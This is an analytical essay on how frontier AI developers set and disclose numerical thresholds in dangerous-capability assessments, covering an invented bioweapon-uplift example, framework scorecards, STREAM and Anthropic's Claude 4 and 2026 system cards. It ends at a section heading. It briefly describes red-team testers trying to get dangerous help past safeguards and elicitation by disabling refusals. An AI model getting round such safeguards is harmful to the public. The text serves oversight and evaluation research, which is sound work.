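# Disclosing numerical thresholds in frontier AI safety assessments, and comply-or-explain rules

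## What thresholds are and where they enter a safety assessment

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before releasing a model, they test it for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, and someone must then decide whether the results are acceptable. Many of these companies have a safety framework, a public policy on how they identify, test for and limit severe risks from their models. The earliest frameworks date from late 2023. Two years later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Developers usually also publish a model report (also called a system card or model card) with each new model, which gives the safety tests and their results.

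Nine of METR's twelve frameworks contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined a threshold for its 166 experts as a point set in advance above which further protective measures are necessary. Some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean only a dangerous ability, while others include the protections that would make the ability tolerable. The narrower sense is more useful because it separates the question of danger from that of protection.

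### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help a small group kill many people with a disease. The developer, its model and its figures are invented.

The developer first defines the harm it fears as an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The figure comes from the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds of damage, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body. The developer then decides how much risk it will tolerate, in this case that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of such an attack. This is a risk threshold, a limit on expected harm that states a probability and a severity. Aviation regulators have long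 set similar limits, such as on the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But they have accident records and well-understood ways for an aircraft to fail, and the Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the lack of such data as a main reason why risk thresholds are hard to apply to AI.

Nobody can directly test whether a model meets a threshold of "1 in 10,000 per year", so the developer needs a threat scenario that specifies the kind of attacker, the route to the harm, and the points on that route where a model might make a difference. Biosecurity specialists help to write it through interviews, workshops and tabletop exercises. The scenario they choose involves a handful of people with undergraduate science training who try to obtain and use a known biological agent. Such people nearly always fail without help.

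The scenario lets the developer work back from the risk it will tolerate to the ability it should worry about. Let $N$ be the number of groups that try in a year, $p$ the chance that any one of them succeeds without the model, and $u$ the factor by which the model multiplies that chance. If every group uses the model and the chances are small, the model adds a yearly risk of about

$$N \times p \times (u-1).$$

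The specialists guess that ten groups try each year and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The risk added by the model then reaches the allowance of 1 in 10,000 when $u$ is 2, meaning that the model doubles each group's chance.

The developer's safety framework is less exact. In it, the developer promises stronger protections for any model that can "significantly help people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon". This is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or hold the model back. It resembles the real thresholds that METR collected, most of which describe in words an attacker's skill and how much the model would help.

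To find out whether the model has reached this level, the developer measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with other available tools. Anthropic has run trials of this sort, in which volunteers had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Anthropic's model, Claude. The invented developer copies this design with two groups of thirty volunteers, and specialists mark each plan out of 100. The developer also tries to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, because a weak attempt would make the model look safer than it is. To do this, it switches off the model's refusals of dangerous requests and coaches the volunteers in how to question the model.

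The result depends a good deal on which tools the comparison group may use. The Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches, one using the tools available at a fixed past date and the other using those available now. The second keeps the baseline current, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", where each model in a series adds a little to what the last one made possible and none of them crosses a threshold.

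Before the trial starts, the developer sets a cut-off, the test score used as evidence of whether a model has reached the capability threshold. Here the score is the ratio between the two groups' average marks, and the cut-off is 2.0. The volunteers with internet access alone average 25 and those with the model average 45, so the score is 1.8, below the cut-off.

The number alone does not decide the matter, so the developer shows the results to a panel of specialists, who are uneasy. Five of the thirty volunteers with the model wrote plans that the markers thought close to workable, and none of the volunteers without it did. The volunteers had two days, whereas an attacker might have months. The panel says it cannot rule the capability out, though it does not rule it in, which would mean concluding from the results that the model has it. The developer decides to treat the threshold as reached.

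Something close to this happened in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had defined its threshold in words, as significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. It released the model under its stronger "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections without having established that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic's stated reason was that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", as quoted by Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

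The invented developer adds safeguards to its model: training it to refuse, filters that block dangerous exchanges, and monitoring of accounts. A safeguard threshold is a measurable standard that these protections must meet. The developer hires testers to try to get dangerous help from the protected model, and sets the threshold at no more than 1 successful attempt in 100. The testers succeed in 6 out of 1,000 attempts, which is within the limit. Real standards at this step are often less precise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) observed that Anthropic's test for its Level 3 deployment safeguards was whether they made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability, with no numerical threshold or measurable performance criterion.

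The release decision comes last. A committee of senior staff reads the trial results, the panel's opinion and the safeguard tests, judges that the remaining risk is within the limit, and releases the model.

### Other lines, and what a compute threshold is for

Schuett and colleagues use "red line" to mean a capability that is unacceptable no matter what protections are in place. Meta's framework used outcome-based thresholds, which start from a list of intolerable outcomes and are crossed if the model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about.

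Training-compute thresholds serve a different purpose. They are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a company can measure easily and which has so far risen along with capability. Legislators use them to decide which models a law covers. The European Union, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations carries systemic risk, a rule the Future of Life Institute discusses. But size does not reliably indicate danger, and the Frontier Model Forum considers compute at best a first filter. The experts in the survey were divided on most questions about compute thresholds, though they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. In the invented case, a compute threshold might explain why the developer had to run an assessment, but it would not help a reader judge whether a ratio of 1.8 was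 reassuring.

### Numbers that rest on words, and words that rest on numbers

The words "significantly help" in the developer's framework corresponded to a figure of 2.0. The framework left the figure out, which makes it look qualitative, but anyone who knew the figure could have checked the score against it.

The 2.0 was much less certain than it looked, because it came from specialists' guesses about how many groups try and how often they succeed. Had they guessed one hundred groups a year instead of ten, the same risk threshold would have allowed the model to raise an attacker's chances by only a tenth ($u = 1.1$). Had they guessed one group, it would have allowed an elevenfold increase. Doubling the marks for a written plan also doesn't necessarily double the chance of a successful attack, so the developer needed a further judgement to apply the scenario's figure to the trial. This difficulty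 seems to be general. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises discussions in which several participants raised the problem of translating between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that when developers quantify these risks, they often get the numbers by consulting experts, because there is no historical record.

Thresholds can be quantitative or qualitative to different degrees, though companies lean one way or the other. Microsoft describes its capability thresholds as qualitative, to allow flexibility, while xAI's framework refers to quantitative ones. Knowing which steps of the assessment use numbers is more informative than either label, because a developer could publish a limit on deaths but no cut-off for any test, or publish cut-offs for every test without stating how much risk is too much.

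### What there is to explain, and to whom

Some proposals would let a developer not publish a numerical threshold, or exceed a published one, if it publicly explains why. The invented case can illustrate each of the four such departures.

- **No number.** The developer writes "significantly help" in its framework, runs the trial and lets the panel decide, without ever having fixed a ratio.
- **A withheld number.** The developer fixes the ratio at 2.0 and keeps it to itself. To an outsider this looks exactly like having no number, unless the developer says which it is.
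- **A changed number.** The developer moves the cut-off from 2.0 to 2.5. It may have a good reason, such as a discovery that the markers were too generous. The timing matters a great deal, since a change made before the trial is a correction and the same change made after a score of 2.2 looks like an excuse.
- **A crossed number.** The score comes out at 2.2 and the developer releases the model anyway.

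A crossed number can mean that the framework worked or that the developer broke its own rule. If a model scores above the cut-off, and the developer applies safeguards that pass their own test before releasing it, the framework has worked as written and the developer has little to explain. If the safeguards let through 5 attempts in 100 against a standard of 1, and the developer still releases the model, it has broken its own rule. None of the four covers the invented developer's decision to add protections to a model that had scored below the cut-off, which was a departure in the cautious direction. A rule that applied only to crossed numbers would miss this decision, even though it shows a lot about how much weight the developer puts on its own test.

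The explanation can go to three audiences. The public, which includes journalists, researchers and rival companies, has only the framework and the model report. A member of the public who knows the cut-off and the score can check whether the developer kept its word and compare this model with the last one. A regulator is a government body with legal powers over the developer. It can receive material that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish, and it can ask why the cut-off is 2.0. An independent assessor is an outside organisation that examines the work itself, usually under a duty of confidence. With access to the sixty plans, it can mark them again and check whether 1.8 was the right score. A developer can therefore disclose a different amount to each audience. It might publish the words "below our cut-off", give the regulator both figures and open the plans to the assessor.

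The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted more than one of these audiences served. They generally agreed that outside parties should be able to verify thresholds, and most thought that a company should announce a breach publicly and inform key stakeholders. They did not agree on what else a company should do after a breach. The survey also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but the paper's summary of what participants generally wanted includes "verifiable", "justified" and "future-proof", not "quantitative". Schuett and colleagues caution that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

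Developers have already accepted part of this in principle. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024); METR counts four more signatories since. The full text is reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it chose them, and to assess whether its models breach them. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. It must give public reasons when its approach changes. It may withhold details from the public if publishing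 them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, but it should then share them with trusted actors such as its home government. The text does not require numerical thresholds. A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, but "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The text does not specify who should be able to make that assessment.

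## What developers publish now

At the Seoul summit, developers promised to set thresholds whose breach could be assessed. To do this, an outsider needs both the threshold, usually found in the safety framework, and the result, found in the model report. Frameworks contain few numbers, and although model reports contain many more, readers often can't tell which ones would have changed the decision.

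### Twelve safety frameworks, scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment, and so on up to 100%. Firm promises earned more than statements that a company "may" do something. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the headings and another for governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

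The scores below are for all the criteria together and for risk analysis and evaluation, the heading that includes thresholds.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
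| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%). Eight companies earned at least 25% for stating a tolerance in words. They lost marks because no company gave a probability for the harm, such as 1 in 10,000 per year, or explained how it had arrived at its tolerance.

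Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds. Most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. None scored above 10% on quantitative thresholds for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues looked for rules such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round the safeguards succeed, but no framework had one. Companies did somewhat better on security against theft of the model, where Google DeepMind scored 50% because it tied its capability levels to a scale of security levels from RAND, a research institute.

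These scores measure written promises. A company that does careful work but writes little about it will score badly, and a company can also promise more than it does. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model report. Stelling and colleagues also did not judge whether thresholds were sensible, so a company could score well with one set far too high. The scores involve judgement, since reasonable people will disagree about where "partially addressed" ends and "moderately addressed" begins. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI scored the two almost equally. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrower focus on explicit commitments.

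Some of the frameworks have changed since. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored dates from May 2025, and Anthropic replaced it in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found anywhere on each criterion. The ceiling is 51% overall and 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, from which they infer that the industry lacks robust approaches to the latter. But OpenAI alone scored 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, without having the best practice on every criterion. Meta scored higher on risk tolerance, and G42 scored 90% on describing security thresholds, where OpenAI scored 10%. A composite of the best practices should therefore score higher than OpenAI, so both ceilings are probably too low, and companies may have more good practice to copy than the study suggests.

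The study is good evidence that quantitative thresholds are rare in frameworks, but it can't show that their absence is a fault. Its criteria reward such thresholds, so a company with good reasons for avoiding them would lose marks anyway.

### How the companies word their thresholds

The numbers that appear in frameworks differ in kind. Some describe the size of a disaster. xAI defined the outcome it wants to prevent as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI set its definition of severe harm much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Neither company said how likely such an event would have to become before it would act, so outsiders can't compare either figure with a test result.

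Google DeepMind's framework expresses risk tolerance in words. It lists "Critical Capability Levels", which it associates with a "heightened risk of severe harm". Stelling and colleagues scored this wording 10% as a statement of risk tolerance because the company did not define those terms. The company declined to set any criterion of acceptable risk for models that might act against their developers' intentions, saying that its levels for that danger were exploratory.

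Meta's framework gives more detail but no number. It names the outcomes the company must prevent, such as widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud, and links them to scenarios and to abilities that would make them possible. One example ability is solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. A tester could use that description, although Meta attached no score to it. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for stating its tolerance in words, the highest mark any company received for this.

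OpenAI and Anthropic have both set numerical thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement in models, such as that from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling, and the company reported no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development" in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The two thresholds are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's uses calendar time between generations, which requires deciding what counts as a generation, while Anthropic's requires estimating how much of the company's progress is due to AI.

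Anthropic's figure gave outsiders something definite to argue about in November 2026. On the 9th, the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in its system card that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On the 10th, it amended the prospectus for its share offering to state that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. The policy applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" the acceleration. The company assessed one model in the card, but based the statement in the prospectus on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

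In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the existing model had crossed the threshold. He cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, possibly by as much as 3, and another estimate of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). The METR estimate concerned a later internal model, though he considered the two models reasonably close in capability. If the estimates hold, they support only the narrower conclusion that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling, because both central estimates were just under 2 and both ranges extended above it. The threshold gives a rate of progress, but readers also need to know how sure the company must be that it is below that rate.

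A company can also make its response to a crossed threshold depend on its competitors. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer had reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would be small. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. A reader would therefore need to know both the threshold and what competitors had done to predict either company's response.

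### What three model reports gave

Cut-offs for particular tests are more likely to appear in model reports. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests. They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro from among the most detailed of the time, so the comparison shows good rather than typical practice.

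The checklist has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human-marked and machine-marked tests. Two analysts rated most of the tests separately, and then all three authors met to settle their differences. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time. The authors sent their ratings to the companies and considered any objections before they finished.

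OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic satisfied 11 of 23 at least partly on its best-reported test, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Across the companies, at least one met the minimum for 16 of the 23 criteria, and for eight of those at least one satisfied the criterion in full. Reed and colleagues conclude that developers could improve a good deal by copying one another.

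Under STREAM, developers should state which results would rule a capability in or out. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" in advance but used them internally. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but left out human experts' scores, which are a natural threshold for ruling a danger out. Its chart therefore showed that the model was better than its predecessors, but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

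None of the three companies stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and none of the reports included a sample question or a full account of elicitation. Reed and colleagues think that Anthropic's thresholds for separate tests were useful, but that readers also need to know how the results would combine into a higher or lower level of risk. A developer could publish in advance a set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk, and revise it as it learns more. Reed and colleagues do not ask for a binding rule.

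A published score can also mislead readers who don't know which version of a test produced it. All three companies used some form of the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI used an easier version, in which the model chooses one right answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. After OpenAI's report, SecureBio published a recommendation to use a harder version, in which the model must pick out every right answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a difference the easier version had not shown. Anthropic used the harder version and set its threshold at the experts' average of 22.1%, which is not comparable with OpenAI's 59%.

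Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports and only at benchmarks, which are scored sets of standard questions or tasks. They left out trials with human participants because STREAM does not cover them. Those trials include the clearest public example of a cut-off for a biological risk.

### The Claude 4 trial, from cut-off to decision

Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, Opus 4 and the less capable Sonnet 4, includes a trial of bioweapons planning. The invented developer modelled its own trial on this one. Such trials were rare at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

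Anthropic measured uplift as success relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, and it gave two cut-offs. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and one of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Anthropic attributed both figures to a threat analysis and said it used a probabilistic model to estimate what an uplift in a trial means in the real world. It acknowledged that writing a plan is a much weaker test than carrying one out, since a real attacker must obtain materials and master practical skills, but it kept similar figures to err on the side of caution.

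Each group had eight to ten participants. The consultancy Deloitte marked their plans against a detailed rubric. People with only basic internet resources averaged 25%, those who also had Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. For Opus 4 the uplift is therefore about

$$\frac{63\%}{25\%} \approx 2.5.$$

Anthropic gives 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, presumably from unrounded averages. The previous model, Sonnet 3.7, had reached 1.53.

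Opus 4 scored below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, and every participant made critical failures, which might also have been reassuring. Anthropic still concluded that the score was too close to that limit to rule the capability out. The Opus 4 group's average was only seven points below the 70% needed to reach 2.8, and Anthropic reported the averages with margins of 11 to 13 points. It judged that Sonnet 4 did not meet the capability threshold.

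Without Anthropic's published figures, a reader could not tell that the upper cut-off was probably out of reach in this trial. Five times the control group's 25% is 125%, so no model could have reached it if the top mark was 100%. Anthropic's alternative was a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also out of reach, because 0.25 plus 0.8 is more than 1. With the control group at 25%, the trial could rule a model out or leave the question open, but probably could not rule one in.

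Anthropic ran the trial as one of several tests for the same capability threshold, and reported a cut-off for nearly all of them.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times |
| Questioning by biosecurity specialists | None; the specialists wrote a report | Substantially increased risk in parts of the process |
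| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above it |
| Knowledge questions on bioweapons | Expert level on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A workable design that evades several screening methods | No design both worked and evaded screening |
| Four tests of laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

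The results are mixed. On one virology task, Opus 4 passed the 80% threshold above which a result counted towards ruling the capability in, and Anthropic wrote only that its concern had increased. It considered the image questions uninformative because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts, and it put little trust in the knowledge questions, where marks depended on human graders. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, between the lower and upper thresholds, where Anthropic's scheme called for more evaluation. A reader with the full table can see that Anthropic had reason to worry about Opus 4, but could not have worked out its decision from the thresholds.

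Anthropic then released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard. Because the numbers were published, outsiders could see that the company had been stricter than its cut-off required, and which score had made it hesitate. Without them, outsiders would have had only the company's statement that it could not rule the danger out.

Anthropic stated that it left some thresholds and results out of the public report because they were sensitive, and that it gave its full assessment to outside testing partners. Readers therefore know that some numbers were withheld, but they cannot tell whether a particular missing number was withheld or never existed. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluated the models for nuclear and radiological risks and gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so, unusually, the government had fuller results than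 the developer. Anthropic ran no tests of its own for chemical risks and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI safety institutes.

### Anthropic's biological reports in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, both defined in words rather than numbers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the lower one, CB-1, as the ability to "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, so the open question with each release is whether the model has reached CB-2.

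Anthropic has expressed growing doubt about its judgements. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had updated its threshold for novel weapons by August, when it published its *Risk Report* (2026), which has a section on the change. On 1 September it held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later it supported its judgement on Claude Opus 5.5 partly by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. It said that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and had not overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model.

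An argument of that form is reasonable for any one release, but using it over several releases can lead to the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum describes. A fixed cut-off would guard against this, as long as the test behind it still measured the right thing.

The November system card for Mythos 5.2 contains many numbers, some of which Mowshowitz quotes. Teams of specialists used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the second, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days; the equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4. More reassuringly, no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated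 how new its ideas were.

Anthropic again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. It released the model to everyone as Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards, and lets vetted organisations apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed about CB-2, but he asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold and doubted that the method would detect when a model did reach it. In 2025 a reader could compare an uplift of 2.53 with a limit of 2.8, but Mowshowitz evidently found no limit to compare with the 15 working days.

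## The case for publishing numerical thresholds

Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have triggered Anthropic's threshold, a typical complaint from people who want thresholds published. They have four independent reasons. If a company fixes a cut-off before testing, a result can contradict its claim of safety, and the company cannot pick a convenient standard after seeing the score. Publishing the cut-off also lets outsiders compare it with other companies' cut-offs and notice if the company later relaxes it.

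### Claims that a result could contradict

A company's claim that its model is safe means little if no test result would have led the company to withdraw the claim. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) found this fault in the reports of all three leading developers, as did Reed and colleagues. OpenAI wrote in spring 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of them, and OpenAI thought the fourth was approaching saturation. OpenAI still judged that o3 was below its threshold, but didn't explain how it had reached that view or what would have changed it.

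Hacking tests are a simpler example. OpenAI ruled out dangerous ability partly on the grounds that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, yet its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. OpenAI had not said beforehand what score would be sufficient, so this result neither supported nor contradicted its claim. The result would have contradicted the claim if the threshold had been 60%, and supported it if the threshold had been 80%.

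STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three model reports, was designed to fix this sort of problem. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the three lead authors separately extended an earlier checklist, merged their drafts, and revised the result with comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then tried a nearly final version on two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response. For each of the 28 criteria, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a full point for meeting a stricter one.

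Under one criterion, the report must at least state whether a score on a single test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a capability of concern. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges that would rule the capability in or out, justify them, and state whether the developer set them before or after the test. The sample answer uses a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices average 60%. The fictional developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because the questions are much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only slight evidence that the model has the skill, and leads to more testing. A company can therefore publish a cut-off that does not by itself determine whether the model is released.

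Another criterion requires the report to state what evidence would have overturned its overall conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. In the sample answer, the developer will raise the model's risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. One is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices, and another is that testers get past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude 4 report gave readers no such rule.

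STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks with a badly chosen threshold. But readers can criticise a bad threshold only if they can see it. Stein-Perlman called two of Anthropic's Claude 4 thresholds "absurd", those for the planning trial and the knowledge questions on bioweapons. He could not have made the same criticism of OpenAI's thresholds, because OpenAI did not publish them.

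### Changes that outsiders can see

If a company replaces "significantly help" with "substantially help" in its framework, outsiders can't tell whether the framework has become stricter or laxer. They could tell if the company changed a numerical threshold from 2.0 to 2.5.

Stein-Perlman found two changes at Anthropic by comparing its publications over time. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company wrote that it considered one set of biology questions saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a capability. In the Claude 4 report, it used the same test, noted that its models scored below the threshold, and did not mention its earlier verdict.

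The other change was in the tests of AI research ability. Anthropic had planned to give a model ten attempts at each task and to count the task as passed if any attempt succeeded. It reasoned that a model which succeeds a tenth of the time could probably be improved to succeed much more often. It later gave models one attempt. The difference is large. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of passing a task under the earlier rule is

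$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65,$$

whereas under the later one it is 0.10. The same model would pass about two thirds of the tasks or one tenth of them.

Stein-Perlman accepts that some changes of this sort may be justified, but complains that companies don't explain them. An outsider can't judge a company's motive by comparing two documents, so publication can at most show that a change needs explaining. To do that, it has to cover how the company runs and interprets its tests as well as the cut-off. Both of Anthropic's changes were to how it ran or interpreted a test, and either could have turned a fail into a pass without any change to the threshold. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. If the cut-off had been 0.5, the first score would have been below it and the second above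 it.

### Comparing one company with another

In 2023 the UK government recommended that companies define thresholds through specific, testable observations, so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms of safety frameworks that do not meet this standard. OpenAI's first framework, for example, used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", which reasonable observers could interpret differently. Observers who cannot agree on what one company's threshold means would struggle to rank several companies by strictness. Some critics therefore want precise numerical limits on risk.

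Published numbers alone don't make companies comparable, since companies use different tests, and even different versions of the same test. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies draw up a common list of "precursory capabilities", the components of a dangerous ability, for all companies to adopt in their frameworks. This is sensible, but it requires agreement across the industry. Until companies share tests, comparison is the weakest of the four reasons for publishing thresholds. The other three apply even to a company whose tests nobody else uses.

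### Fixing the standard before the score

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, one of the main arguments for setting limits in advance is that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. For example, a company could choose a cut-off to suit a score it already has, then publish both on the same day.

McCaslin and colleagues draw on the experience of other sciences. After many published findings failed to replicate, psychologists and other researchers began registering their predictions before running experiments. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, exposing many patients to heart risks. A cut-off set in advance would not by itself have stopped Merck from hiding results, but the case shows why readers may want more than a company's word when a product's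 sale depends on the evidence.

In AI testing, the simplest safeguard is for the developer to send its cut-offs to an outside body beforehand. In STREAM's sample answer, the fictional developer shares its five conditions with the British and American government institutes that test AI models. The developer may still change its interpretation if it learns something new, but it should acknowledge the change.

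The outside body also helps when details are dangerous to publish. A cut-off for a test of one step in making a weapon might reveal which step is hardest, or how close models have come to mastering it. Under STREAM, developers lose no marks for leaving out such details if they state in the model report that they gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's attestation. Similarly, under the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, developers would publish their main findings and their results on public benchmarks, share full threat models and detailed interpretations within trusted networks, and keep specific model weaknesses private. A cut-off could plausibly be published or shared only within trusted networks.

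Some organisations already do this kind of work. SecureBio has assessed several models before release, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and published its report on GPT-5.5 independently of the developer. Two of its staff co-wrote STREAM.

Some reasons for disclosure therefore do not require a public number. If a developer confidentially gives its threshold to a trustworthy assessor in advance, it cannot choose its standard afterwards, and the assessor can report that a result contradicted a claim or that the standard was later weakened. However, the public would have to rely on the assessor for all of this and could not use the number to compare companies.

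### The assumptions behind a cut-off

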